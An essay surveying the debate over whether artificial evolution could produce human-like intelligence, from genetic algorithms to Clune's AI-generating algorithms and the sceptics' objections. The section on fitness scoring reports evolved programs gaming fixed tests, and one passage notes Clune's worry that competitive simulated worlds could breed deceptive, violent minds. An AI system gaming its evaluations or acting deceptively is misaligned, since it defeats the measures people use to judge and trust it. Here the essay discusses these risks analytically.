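# Evolution as optimisation, and whether simulated evolution could produce human-like intelligence

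## Natural selection, genetic algorithms and the question

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when heritable differences affect how many offspring individuals leave. Over a very long time, selection and chance produced all life on Earth, including humans, without a designer. Since the 1950s, computer scientists have written programs that imitate this process by keeping a population of candidate solutions, discarding the poor ones and making altered copies of the good ones. Some of the people who wrote the first such programs hoped to evolve a mind this way. Whether anyone could do so depends partly on computers, but at least as much on what selection does in nature and what it needed to do it.

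### How selection works

Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differential reproduction. For example, mice that live among owls differ in how well they hear, and sharp-eared parents tend to have sharp-eared young. Owls catch fewer of the sharp-eared mice, which therefore leave more offspring. A generation later, a larger share of the population hears well, although no individual mouse's hearing has improved. If hearing depended only on diet, the owls would still catch more of the mice that hear poorly, but the survivors would not pass on their better hearing, so the change would not carry over to the next generation. New variation comes from mutation (errors in copying genes) and, in sexual species, from recombination, which shuffles the parents' genes into new combinations.

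One turn of the cycle is x[t+1] = s(v(x[t])), where x[t] is the population at time t, v is random variation and s is selection. The output of one turn is the input of the next.

Biologists separate the genotype, the inherited instructions, from the phenotype, the body and behaviour that develop from them. In *An Introduction to Simulated Evolutionary Optimization*, David Fogel (1994) stresses that selection acts directly only on the phenotype, and that a single gene can affect several traits and a single trait can depend on many genes. A small genetic change may therefore alter a good deal of behaviour at once, and quite different genotypes may produce the same behaviour.

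In biology, fitness is the expected reproductive success of an individual or genotype. A sterile athlete has a fitness of zero, however strong or healthy. Biologists use expected rather than actual success because chance events, such as a lightning strike, can kill even the mouse with the best hearing.

In 1932 the biologist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape, an image biologists still use, in which each genotype is a location and its fitness is the height there. Suppose a genotype has two positions, each 0 or 1, and the four possibilities 00, 01, 10 and 11 have fitnesses of 0.7, 0.1, 0.0 and 1.0. The fittest genotype, 11, is two mutations away from 00, but either first mutation lowers fitness. So 00 is a local peak, higher than all its neighbours but not the highest point, and a population that has gathered there may stay. A real genome has millions of positions and so millions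 of directions in which to move, which makes intuitions about three-dimensional hills a poor guide to how often real populations get stuck.

The picture of a fitness landscape makes natural selection look like an optimisation process, one that reliably moves a system towards states that rank high on some measure. Biologists dispute how far selection really does this. Genetic algorithms fit the description more clearly, because a programmer chooses the measure.

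### The genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm is a program that repeatedly scores, selects, recombines and mutates a population of candidate solutions. The candidates are usually strings of ones and zeros, which might encode the shape of a wing or the wiring of a small neural network. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (1996), in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, gives the simplest version roughly as follows:

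1. Generate a population of random strings.
2. Score each string with a fitness function, the rule that says how good a candidate is.
3. Draw pairs of parents at random, with better odds for higher scorers.
4. With some probability (0.7 is typical), cut both parents at the same random point and swap the tails, making two children. Otherwise just copy the parents.
5. Flip each bit of each child with a small probability, often about 0.001.
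6. Replace the old population with the children and go back to step 2.

Populations commonly run from 50 to 1,000 strings, and a run often lasts 50 to 500 generations.

In one example, the strings are eight bits long and the score is the number of ones. Two parents score 5 each, and the program cuts them after the fourth bit.

| | String | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 1111 0010 | 5 |
| Parent B | 0100 1111 | 5 |
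| Child 1 | 1111 1111 | 8 |
| Child 2 | 0100 0010 | 2 |

The first child has the good half of each parent, and the second has what was left over. Crossover didn't change the total number of ones, which is still ten, so the average score is still 5. It only spread the scores out, which gives selection differences to act on. The cut was also lucky, because at the other six of the seven possible places, the better child would score only 6 or 7.

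Suppose mutation then flips the third bit of Child 2, giving 01100010, which scores 3. This gain is also luck, because mutation flips bits at random, and any flip in Child 1 would have lowered its score by a point. At a mutation rate of 0.001 per bit, an eight-bit child is unchanged more than 99 times in 100. Selection follows, and under the usual rule a string's chance of becoming a parent at each draw is its share of the total score. If these two were the whole population, Child 1 would be chosen at each draw with probability 8/11, about 73 per cent, and Child 2 with probability 3/11.

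So weaker strings sometimes reproduce, and the best string can be lost. In Mitchell's four-string example, the top scorer disappears in the first generation even though the population's average score rises from 3 to 3.5. To prevent such losses, some programmers copy the best string unchanged into each new generation, which is called elitism.

With eight bits there are only 256 strings, and a computer could check them all. With 100 bits there are more than 10^30. David Fogel ran a genetic algorithm on the 100-bit version, starting with 100 random strings, and it rapidly converged on strings made up entirely of 1s. This is much better than blind guessing, but the problem is about as easy as possible for a genetic algorithm because the fitness landscape has a single peak and every added 1 increases fitness. Nobody has shown that a similar path of steady improvement leads from a worm's nervous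 system to a human brain.

Genetic algorithms are one branch of evolutionary search, which covers all methods that improve candidates by variation and selection. The basic form of another branch, evolution strategies, adds small random amounts to a candidate's numerical settings and keeps the variants that do best.

Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates which direction to change each parameter (adjustable number) in a model to reduce the model's error locally, then shifts all the parameters at once. Evolutionary search can work with much less information, often a single score per candidate. The programming handbook *Clever Algorithms* notes that in the ones-counting task, the score gives the number of correct bits but not their positions.

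### Written fitness and natural fitness

In the example, a person decided that ones were good. In engineering generally, the programmer writes the fitness function, and the algorithm favours whatever the function rewards, whether or not the programmer intended it.

Nature has no such written rule, and nothing in it computes a score to determine which mice breed. A mouse's fitness depends on the place where it lives, including the winters, owls, parasites and other mice there. What makes a mouse fit also changes. Mitchell calls the idea of populations travelling over an unchanging landscape biologically unrealistic, because an organism's fitness depends on the other organisms around it. When mice hear better, owls that fly quietly gain an advantage, which in turn makes good hearing more useful to mice. Biologists call this coevolution, in which each population is part of the environment that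 selects the others.

Writers on the subject often blur the distinction. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis of the case for evolving machine intelligence, refer to "the fitness functions for natural organisms". The phrase is harmless if readers don't take it to mean that nature has an explicit function, but much of the dispute over simulated evolution depends on the difference. Someone who writes a fitness function can aim it at intelligence, which nature never did. They must also find a rule that can distinguish slightly better thinking from slightly worse at every stage from the simplest nervous system upward, whereas the natural environment did this without anyone's help.

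A middle course is to program a world without a fitness score. In *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, Mitchell and Forrest (1993) call a fitness function imposed from outside "exogenous" and fitness that emerges from an agent's life "endogenous". Their example of endogenous fitness is a simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, in which agents wander a grid that holds food, predators and hiding places. Agents die if they run out of energy or fail to escape a predator, and they can reproduce if they have enough energy. The program doesn't rank them. The programmer's choices still affect selection, though, through the design of the environment. Ackley and Littman wrote the physics of their world, and in a world that small, agents may gain little from any behaviour cleverer than walking towards food.

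### Evolution and learning

Evolution changes a population across generations, while learning changes an individual within its lifetime. What a mouse learns about owls does not enter its genes. But the two processes interact, and this matters here because human intelligence depends heavily on learning. The genome supplies a brain that can acquire language or arithmetic over years.

Mitchell and Forrest describe a very small model of the interaction between learning and evolution, built by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. Each individual is a network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the roughly one million on-off combinations works. The genotype fixes each connection as on or off, or leaves it open to learning. An individual then gets 1,000 random guesses at its open connections, and the sooner it finds the right combination, the higher its fitness.

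Without learning, this landscape is flat except for one spike, and evolution found the spike only when the networks could learn. A network with ten connections fixed correctly and ten left open has 1,024 combinations to try, so 1,000 guesses give it about a 62 per cent chance of success. One with fifteen correct and five open has only 32 combinations and almost always succeeds early. Learning therefore gives partly correct genotypes partial credit, which adds slopes to the spike that selection can climb. This is a case of the Baldwin effect, in which the ability to learn a trait makes it easier for evolution to build the trait in.

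Random guessing is a highly unrealistic model of learning, as Hinton and Nowlan knew, and their task is artificial. But Ackley and Littman got a similar result in their grid world. Populations that both evolved and learned survived longest, followed closely by those that only learned, while those that only evolved did far worse. Anyone hoping to evolve a mind would presumably be trying to evolve a good learner, and would then have to train each candidate before evaluating it.

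### Early attempts to evolve intelligence

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers might take fifty years to write an adult mind by hand. As a quicker method, he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and educating it, then trying another child program to see whether it learned better. He compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

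Turing did not want to copy evolution faithfully. He wrote in the paper that "the survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages". He thought an intelligent experimenter should be able to do better, above all by tracing the cause of a weakness and thinking of a change that would fix it, which mutation cannot do.

In the 1960s the engineer Lawrence Fogel, David's father, made the first sustained attempt. He held that intelligent behaviour requires predicting one's environment and using the predictions to choose responses that suit a goal. *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution* (Fogel, Owens and Walsh, 1965) proposed to reach artificial intelligence by evolving finite-state machines. These are simple devices that read a symbol, emit another and switch between a limited number of internal states. The program mutated a machine, ran parent and offspring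 on the symbols seen so far, and kept whichever scored higher.

The tasks were modest. In *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines*, Fogel, Angeline and Fogel later returned to one from 1966, which was to predict the endlessly repeating sequence 101110011101. Over 750 generations, the best of 100 machines approached perfect prediction. The program found a pattern that nobody had coded into it, though the pattern was only twelve symbols long.

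John Holland, at the University of Michigan, developed the genetic algorithm in the same decade and set out its theory in *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975). According to Mitchell, Holland originally aimed more to study natural adaptation and bring its mechanisms into computers than to solve any particular problem. In *Genetic Algorithms* (1992), an article for general readers, Holland called living organisms "consummate problem solvers" that outdo the best computer programs.

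Genetic algorithms had a more mixed record in engineering. Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, written for a volume in Holland's honour, judged that they had ended up with only a modest role as a design tool in science and engineering. In 1994 David Fogel had recommended simulated evolution for the problems where gradient methods struggled, those with noisy scores or many local peaks. But developers train the leading AI systems of 2026 mainly by gradient descent, with evolutionary search in supporting roles. The abilities of those systems therefore do not settle what evolution on a computer could achieve.

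### The question

People disagree about whether a computer running artificial evolution could produce human-like intelligence. Some think it could, because natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, and a fast enough computer could run a comparable amount of selection in far less time. Sceptics reply that a genetic algorithm cannot recreate the conditions that made natural selection productive, especially a rich physical world full of other evolving creatures. Others accept the human brain as proof that a physical process can produce intelligence, but think engineers would do better to build it without using evolution.

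## The view that rerunning evolution on computers would work

In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) writes that setting up a simple algorithm and letting it generate intelligence is "the only approach that we are certain can work", because evolution on Earth has already done it. A team that designs a mind by hand may discover late that it has missed an essential part.

But Clune's certainty is based on a single run of evolution, which lasted about four billion years and used a whole planet. Concluding that a computer program could also produce human-like intelligence requires several more premises.

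### The argument from evolutionary algorithms

Shulman and Bostrom set those premises out in what they call the argument from evolutionary algorithms. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, it was not hard for evolutionary processes to produce human intelligence.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to run genetic algorithms that match, on a human timescale, all the relevant selection in our evolutionary past.
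4. So, before long, genetic algorithms will produce results comparable to some of evolution's, including human-level intelligence.

"Not hard" here means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and that evolution gets there on most planets with life, though it may take billions of years. At the other extreme, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that workable designs are so rare that evolution produces one on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

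Nobody in the debate rejects the first premise, but biologists disagree about how much of the brain's form selection explains. If chance or the mechanics of growth also shaped much of it, a program that matched only the selection would leave out part of what produced the brain. Critics of the second premise object that observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely that happens. The third premise depends on the cost of computing and on whether natural selection can be treated as an amount of optimisation that anyone could match. Sceptics about simulated environments mostly attack the step from the premises to the conclusion. They argue that matching the amount of selection is not enough, because a population of mice could undergo as much selection for thick fur as for thinking.

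Shulman and Bostrom analyse the argument without endorsing it. They doubt the computing premise in particular, because a straightforward simulation would remain infeasible even after another century of regular doublings in computer power. A more cautious advocate could drop "before long" and claim only that a rerun would work on a large enough computer, whenever one exists. This weaker claim avoids the objection about computing power, but not the objections about luck and environment.

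The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers also used human evolution to argue that machine intelligence is possible. Their arguments don't specify a method, so they don't support rerunning evolution in particular.

### What an engineer could leave out

Few people who hold this view want to copy evolution exactly. They expect to need far less computation than nature used, because natural selection was not directed at intelligence and much of it favoured other traits.

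Shulman and Bostrom list the main sources of waste in evolution. A good deal of selection went into the chemistry cells use to obtain energy, which a programmer can skip because computers run on electricity. More went into the contest between immune systems and parasites. Intelligence also has drawbacks for an animal. A cleverer mouse may need more food or take longer to mature, and if owls kill most mice within months, it has little time to benefit from what it learns. Selection for intelligence is then weak or absent. Improvements spread slowly, which delays any later improvements that build on them.

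Mutation is also wasteful, since the same lethal mutations keep recurring. A program could record them and use the results of one mutation to predict the effects of similar ones. An engineer may notice when a population is stuck on a local peak and make it explore more widely, or give it an easier intermediate task.

Testing could take less computation as well. In the wild, a brain is tested over the animal's whole life, but a program might compare two candidates on a few well-chosen problems. Those problems could test abstract reasoning and leave out fast reflexes and sharp eyesight. Shulman and Bostrom think these savings together could plausibly reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they could not say whether by 5, 10 or 25.

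They also cite the AI researcher Shane Legg, who in 2008 saw promise in environments where an engineer selects for intelligence alone, using tests that gradually become harder.

Clune thinks direct selection of this kind is unlikely to work for anything as ambitious as general intelligence. He borrows an example from the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which someone tries to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. All the bacteria would fail equally, and the test would give no guidance until something had evolved with roughly the intelligence of a child. A test can also favour the wrong improvements. Rewarding engineers for heating food slightly faster would not have led to the microwave oven, because the technology came from radar. Legg's graded tests would help with the bacteria, but their author would have to know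 in advance which early abilities lead to reasoning.

### Where to start the simulation

In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, the machine-learning researcher Awni Hannun (2021) compares four places where an engineer who wants to skip part of evolution could begin.

| Starting point | What the designer supplies | What the computer must find |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent evolution | The basic rules of an artificial physics or chemistry | Self-replication, heredity and everything after them |
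| Meta-evolutionary algorithm | A population that can already reproduce, with rough rules of heredity, development and selection | Better rules, and better organisms |
| Evolutionary algorithm | The same kinds of rules, permanently fixed | Better genotypes |
| Machine learning | A network design, a goal and a training method | The network's parameters |

A simulation that starts at an early stage of evolution requires fewer assumptions from its designer, so it is less likely to rule out the designs that would have led to intelligence. But it needs more computation, most of which produces nothing interesting. The people running it also might not recognise success, because self-replicators can be hard to spot in a huge simulation.

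Hannun writes the trade-off as a sum to minimise:

S* = arg min [C(S) + T(S)]

Let S be a point in the history of life, C(S) the complexity of the most advanced organism alive at S, and T(S) the time from S until human intelligence evolved. S* is the best point at which to start a simulation. Hannun estimates that complexity stayed low for about 3.5 billion years after the Earth formed, then rose steeply once large multicellular organisms appeared. Starting with a digital analogue of those organisms would skip most of the time evolution took to reach human intelligence, and they are still simple enough to program.

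By that stage life had DNA, a way of reading it and several sources of variation, though sexual reproduction and the control of genes continued to evolve. Hannun therefore favours the meta-evolutionary algorithm, which starts with rough versions of these mechanisms and lets them improve.

The formula is of limited help because its answer depends on how one converts complexity and time into common units. Suppose three starting points have complexities of 1, 2 and 8 and remaining times of 10, 3 and 1. The sums are 11, 5 and 9, so the middle start is best. If time counts ten times as much, the sums become 101, 32 and 18, and the latest start is best. Hannun doesn't say how to choose the conversion rate, and drew the complexity curve by personal judgement.

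A better reason for the same choice is that a simulation starting after complex cells appeared would not have to repeat what may have been a very unlikely event. Hannun cites the biochemist Nick Lane's argument that complex cells arose from a very improbable merger of two simpler organisms, and that large genomes and complex animals depended on it. Multicellularity was probably not the bottleneck, since it has evolved independently at least 25 times.

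The designer still has to replace whatever else the early history produced. Eric Baum, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, argues that the organisation of the genome, which predates nervous systems, itself helps an evolutionary search. Hannun's rough starting rules would have to provide the same benefit. Hannun also admits to reasoning from a sample of one, and recommends that researchers spread their money over several starting points.

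### AI-generating algorithms

Clune's proposal for AI-generating algorithms is the most developed research programme of this kind. Such an algorithm would learn for itself everything needed to produce general AI, which Clune defines as AI at least as smart as humans. In what Clune calls the manual approach, researchers instead invent the parts of a mind one by one and then work out how to combine them.

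The case for this view rests partly on the history of machine learning. In computer vision, researchers first tried to program the whole system. Later they designed detectors for edges and textures by hand and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they let the system learn everything from data, which worked better. Clune expects the same to happen to the design of learning systems.

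The programme has two loops. A slow outer loop produces learners, as evolution produced brains, and in a fast inner loop each learner learns. The outer loop can be very wasteful, provided that the learners it eventually produces need only a few examples to master something new. Clune divides the work into three parts:

- **Learned architectures.** A search algorithm, instead of a person, chooses how to wire the network. Brains contain many different modules in a particular arrangement, and Clune thinks designing anything like that by hand would be daunting.
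- **Learned learning algorithms.** One method looks for initial settings from which a network can master any of a family of tasks after a little ordinary training. Another trains a network with internal memory on many tasks, until the activity inside it works as a learning procedure of its own.
- **Generated environments.** The algorithm also invents the worlds and problems on which the learners train, in a useful order.

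Clune considers the last part the hardest. Programs that play against themselves meet steadily better opponents, but the game never changes, so a program that only plays Go will never learn to write poetry. POET, an algorithm Clune helped to write, changes the environment as well. It begins with a simulated robot on an easy obstacle course. When the robot does well, POET copies the course and alters it slightly. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots, and then trains the best of them on it. POET describes each course by a few numbers, such as the width of the gaps, so it can never produce a door or a game of chess.

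With a richer description, the program would need a way to distinguish good worlds from bad ones. Clune does not have an answer, but suggests favouring worlds that experienced agents learn faster than beginners do. He hopes that general intelligence would eventually appear as the solution to one of these worlds, as it did on Earth, without anyone having to define it.

Clune insists that this is not an "evolutionary approach", since the outer loop could use gradient descent or some other method. He also avoids the label for tactical reasons, because many machine-learning researchers had written off evolutionary methods and might dismiss the idea by association. The distinction matters because evolution on Earth shows only that a very similar process can work. Each substitution that makes the project feasible, whether a different outer loop, a later start or an abstract world, also makes it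 less like the one case known to have succeeded. Clune predicts that researchers will find the essential principles and cut the computation needed by orders of magnitude, but this is a hope about future research.

In 2019 Clune expected the manual approach to produce better systems in the near to middle term, and so far it has. But Clune thought, with high uncertainty, that AI-generating algorithms were more likely to reach general AI first. One danger is that a simulated world built on ruthless competition could produce minds prone to violence and deception, because those traits helped them win.

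### Stanley's case for evolving brain-like networks

Stanley, who has spent over two decades designing algorithms inspired by evolution, makes a narrower claim. In *The Case for Evolution in Engineering Brains* (2013), the abstract of a talk, he argues that evolutionary algorithms have an essential role in designing architectures that perform like brains. He argues that some of the subtleties of neural organisation may be reproducible only by evolving them, whereas many researchers hope to find the brain's basic mechanisms and rebuild them.

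Stanley gave a more specific reason in an August 2025 podcast interview, published as The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 316*. Two networks can give the same answers but be organised very differently inside. One that recognises faces may have no single representation of their symmetry, so it has to learn the left and right halves separately. Another may link unrelated features, as if lengthening a person's arm also enlarged the nose. Genomes largely avoid both faults, since the two sides of a body develop from mostly the same genes. Stanley thinks these faults will make it harder for networks to keep learning or to create anything very new. Gradient descent produced such faults in networks that Stanley and colleagues examined. Stanley would bet that large language models have them too, but says there isn't yet enough evidence.

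The idea grew out of Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. A tiny neural network drew each picture. Stanley concedes that having people do the selecting was a kind of cheating. At most, the work supports building networks up through many selected steps. It doesn't show that blind selection in a simulated world would be enough. Stanley also pointed to the lack of new mathematics from AI systems, but the proofs of 2026 have made that point out of date.

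### The view in 2025 and 2026

Clune and Stanley still take evolution as their model, but neither is now mainly trying to evolve a brain from scratch. Stanley leads a nine-person team at Lila Sciences that works on open-endedness, meaning search that keeps producing interesting discoveries indefinitely. The company's profile of the team, *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), gives biological evolution as the best example and quotes Lehman, now also on the team, as saying "A simple brainless algorithm produced us." The team's practical goals, however, include new materials and RNA medicines. In earlier work at OpenAI, Stanley and Lehman used language models to suggest promising changes to programs, where a genetic algorithm would use random mutation.

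Clune's *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* uses "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" interchangeably. Clune co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence, which came out of secrecy in May 2026 with $650 million, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. That month Clune repeated the 2019 prediction that this approach would probably be the fastest path. In *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, the Japanese company Sakana AI, which has set up a laboratory for self-improving AI, also appeals to the way evolution builds on its past discoveries. *Hyperagents* (2026) cites Clune's 2019 paper and pursues systems that improve both what they make and how they make improvements. Progress on Clune's three parts remains uneven, and a 2026 review, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, still describes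 research on generated environments as "very sparse".

Projects that begin with language models start very late, in Hannun's terms. The models have already learned from a great deal of human writing, so even complete success would not show that variation and selection could produce intelligence without such writing.

Some researchers stay closer to the original idea. Miikkulainen's *Open-ended Neuroevolution* (2026) lists features of biological evolution that might make evolved networks more powerful, including weaker selection, mass extinctions and the joint evolution of body and brain. Zare's *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) proposes abandoning gradient descent. In Zare's proposed world, small units vary blindly and compete for a limited supply of energy, and they are not scored for intelligence. The proposal is theoretical, with no working system. Zare concedes that the rule for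 gaining and losing energy is a designed selection criterion, so the designer's choices would still shape the outcome, as they did in Ackley and Littman's grid world.

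## The view that a genetic algorithm cannot recreate the conditions

Sceptics about rerunning evolution accept that natural selection produced the human brain, but doubt that a programmer could reproduce whatever made selection so productive. Most think faster computers would remove only part of the difficulty. They give four reasons, which concern how candidates are scored, the role of other organisms, the range of possible designs, and the poor record of evolved software. Some sceptics accept one of these reasons and reject another.

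### What to score

A genetic algorithm needs a fitness function, and nobody knows how to write one for general intelligence. Clune wants to automate the production of minds, but he supplies much of the sceptics' case on this point. Scientists and philosophers have tried for centuries to define and measure intelligence. Even with a good measure, the bacteria in Stanley and Lehman's example would all fail the test, so their scores would be uninformative. Clune thinks a misleading score is worse, because the search can get stuck on a low local peak.

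Candidates can also game a fixed test. Suppose someone wants to evolve a walking robot and scores each one by how far its body ends up from where it started. A tall robot that topples forward will do well without taking a step. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories, chosen from 90 submissions, by researchers whose evolving programs had surprised them. In one group of stories, the fitness function didn't express what the experimenter wanted. The stories were picked for being surprising, so they don't show how often this happens. But it can happen with any fixed test, because selection favours any way of getting a high score. With a fixed set of puzzles, candidates might evolve a separate trick for each one.

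Natural selection also acts on effects of behaviour that appear years later. A mouse that hides seeds in autumn gains nothing until winter, and before then a mouse that eats every seed at once may look healthier. A human parent's decisions can affect how many grandchildren survive decades later. Natural selection can act on such delayed effects because it has no set end point, whereas a programmer must decide when each test ends. A ten-minute test won't select for plans that bring benefits only after ten years, and simulating ten years for every candidate would use up much of the computation that Shulman and Bostrom hope to save with short tests.

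One reply is to do without a fitness score, as Ackley and Littman did in their grid world. Simulated organisms cannot cheat in such a world, because any trick that leads to more offspring counts as fitness. But the difficulty is then to design surroundings in which intelligence leads to more offspring.

A fixed score may also produce broader abilities than sceptics expect. Large language models get much of their training from a single task, predicting the next piece of a text, and they acquire a wide range of abilities from it. However, those texts already contain much human thought, and someone starting from simple nervous systems has no comparable material to test them on.

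### The other organisms

In the simplest genetic algorithm, every candidate faces the same unchanging task, such as producing a string of all ones, and candidates affect one another only by competing for places in the next generation. A population can finish such a task. Our ancestors, however, coevolved with predators, prey, parasites and partners, so they had to keep adapting as these changed too. *Creativity in Evolution* links this constant change to the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

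Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, tested how much rivals matter. They used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. A language model wrote and altered the warriors, and an evolutionary algorithm kept the better ones. Evolving warriors against a single opponent produced specialists. Together they beat or drew with 283 of 294 warriors written by people, but any one of them beat only about 28 per cent.

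The researchers then ran the search in rounds, adding each champion to the opposition:

w[t] = arg max over w of E[fitness(w; w[0], …, w[t−1])]

Here w[t] is the warrior chosen in round t, and E is the average over repeated battles. Each new warrior should do as well as possible in battles that include all the earlier ones. Over many rounds, the chosen warriors became more general and did better against human-written warriors they had not faced before.

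This supports the sceptics' claim that a fixed task encourages narrow tricks, but it also shows that a program can generate its own opponents, at least in a small world. The competitive pressure weakens here, though, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition than the one before. Separate runs also drifted towards similar behaviour. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, which it may be, but it looks more like settling on one good strategy than like the spread of new ways of living that occurred on Earth.

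The roboticist Alan Winfield thinks rivals are not enough, and *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* (2014) stresses niche construction, the process by which organisms change the conditions in which they and others evolve. A mouse's burrow, for instance, can house other animals, and the mouse's own descendants will be selected to live in it. Winfield concludes that evolving anything much more complex than today's artificial creatures will require "scaffolds", meaning many artificial species evolving together in complete ecosystems. Those ecosystems would also have to run long enough for real progress. Winfield expects the energy required to be prohibitive too, and Robohub's *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?* (2014) gives his estimate of about 200 years of total human energy use.

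Some experimental evidence supports the importance of surroundings. Winfield cites work by Joshua Auerbach and Josh Bongard, who evolved virtual creatures to cross ridged, icy ground and found that more complex environments drove the evolution of more complex bodies. The simulations took 100 years of processor time, even though the creatures did nothing except move.

Winfield says how much of life on Earth was needed for humans to evolve "is something we cannot know", because the species and their niches are too interdependent to separate. Winfield's lowest estimate of the energy used leaves out insects and plants after they branched away from our ancestors, a choice Winfield calls controversial because humans depend on both for food. I expect this uncertainty to be a problem for both sides, since Winfield cannot show that a complete ecosystem is necessary and a designer cannot tell which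 parts are safe to leave out.

Clune agrees that rivals alone are not enough, and thinks many earlier artificial worlds failed because researchers built the non-living environment by hand and left it fixed. Clune proposes having the program generate the environments as well, which POET has so far done only for simple obstacle courses.

### Where to search

Jennifer Lin's *A review of the bio anchors report* (2022) critiques a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had used the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history as a rough upper limit on what it would take to develop advanced AI. Lin doubted that this was an upper limit, because more computation doesn't help a program whose search can't reach the right designs.

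*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists three further things that Lin says a rerun would need: a complex environment, a space of brain designs like the one evolution explored, and a way to connect the two, such as simulated bodies with senses and limbs. Unlike Winfield, Lin does not expect the environment to be a technological bottleneck, given the state of virtual reality, though running it could be expensive. The space of brain designs is harder to recreate.

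A search space is the set of all designs that a program can produce. If the programmer's encoding allows only networks in which signals travel one way, no amount of selection will produce a feedback loop. Lin points out that brains combine forward and feedback connections in complicated ways, follow complicated rules for how their activity changes from moment to moment, and rewire themselves during life. Nobody knows which of these features intelligence requires, so a narrow search space might exclude every design capable of intelligence.

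A wide space has the opposite problem, which is that it contains too many possibilities to test them all. If each of ten neurons may or may not send a connection to each of the other nine, there are 2^90 possible wiring diagrams, or about 10^27. A computer testing a billion billion of them per second would need about 39 years. For 302 neurons, the number in a much-studied roundworm, there are about 10^27,000 diagrams, not counting the different strengths each connection could have.

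These numbers make exhaustive search hopeless, but evolution doesn't search exhaustively. A genetic algorithm solves the 100-bit ones-counting task quickly because each correct bit raises the score. Evolution's success depends on whether selection can reach good designs through a series of improvements. Lin objects that nobody can specify a space that contains a general intelligence and also lets selection reach it this way.

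Biological development helps to provide these conditions. A genome guides a process of growth in which tissues respond to one another, so when a mutation lengthens a mouse's leg, the muscles, blood vessels and nerves grow to match. A small genetic change thus produces a coordinated bodily change that has some chance of being useful. Most artificial encodings instead list the parts of a body separately. If a mutation lengthens a simulated robot's leg, the motor and the controller stay as they were, and the robot probably falls over. Selection then discards the longer leg before later mutations can supply the adjustments that might have made it an improvement.

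Programmers can imitate biological development to some extent. In Picbreeder, for example, one mutation could change many parts of a picture together. But this is much simpler than growing a brain, and biological development is itself a product of evolution.

The sharpest disagreement with Lin came in the comments on the review. One reader thought the objection assumed that the brain has some special ingredient outside the designs AI researchers already know. Given the history of AI and what is known about the brain, this reader called a 5 per cent probability of such an ingredient generous, and guessed that Cotra would say 10 per cent and Lin 50. Lin accepted this description of the dispute, and replied that Cotra's calculation leaves the probability as a free parameter, which may matter more than anything the calculation determines.

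Evidence since 2022 favours the reader. People built the AI systems that proved major theorems in 2026 without copying the brain's wiring, so the search spaces that people know how to specify contain far more ability than many sceptics expected. This weakens Lin's point about search less than the point about missing ingredients, because people chose the designs of those systems and trained them mainly by gradient descent, which uses information that random mutation lacks.

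### The record of evolved software

If artificial evolution can build complex things, it should have built some by now. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy looked for examples and found no case in which anyone had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human intervention. "Non-trivial" means that an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. "From scratch" means that the search doesn't begin with an existing version, although the new program may use ready-made components.

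One system needed 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi", and 6,057,200 to produce one that printed "I love all humans". Another review, which Yampolskiy quotes, found that evolved programs had at most two nested loops. Yampolskiy judged that the field's more impressive results, including those its researchers advertised as matching human work, were optimisations of solutions to particular problems rather than new software.

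Yampolskiy then weighs six explanations:

| Possible explanation | Yampolskiy's assessment |
|---|---|
| The programmers made mistakes | Highly unlikely, given the thousands of researchers involved |
| The algorithms don't represent evolution properly | Critics should specify a better version and test it |
| The simulated environments are too simple | Probably not, since the internet and virtual worlds are complex |
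| Computers are too slow or have too little memory | Very likely |
| Software is unsuited to evolution | Possible, but would cast doubt on the evolution of species too |
| Darwin's theory is wrong or incomplete | An extraordinary claim, to consider only after excluding the rest |

The third assessment is hasty, because complexity helps only if it affects which organisms reproduce. The virtual world Second Life, one of Yampolskiy's examples, is full of things that interest human visitors, but a simple digital organism could get nothing from them.

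The fourth is more plausible. Yampolskiy compares evolutionary algorithms to neural networks, which disappointed people for decades and then improved greatly with more data and computing power. But he also writes in the paper's conclusion that the space of working programs is very large and discrete, so small improvements don't lead smoothly from one program to the next. Faster computers might do little to solve that problem.

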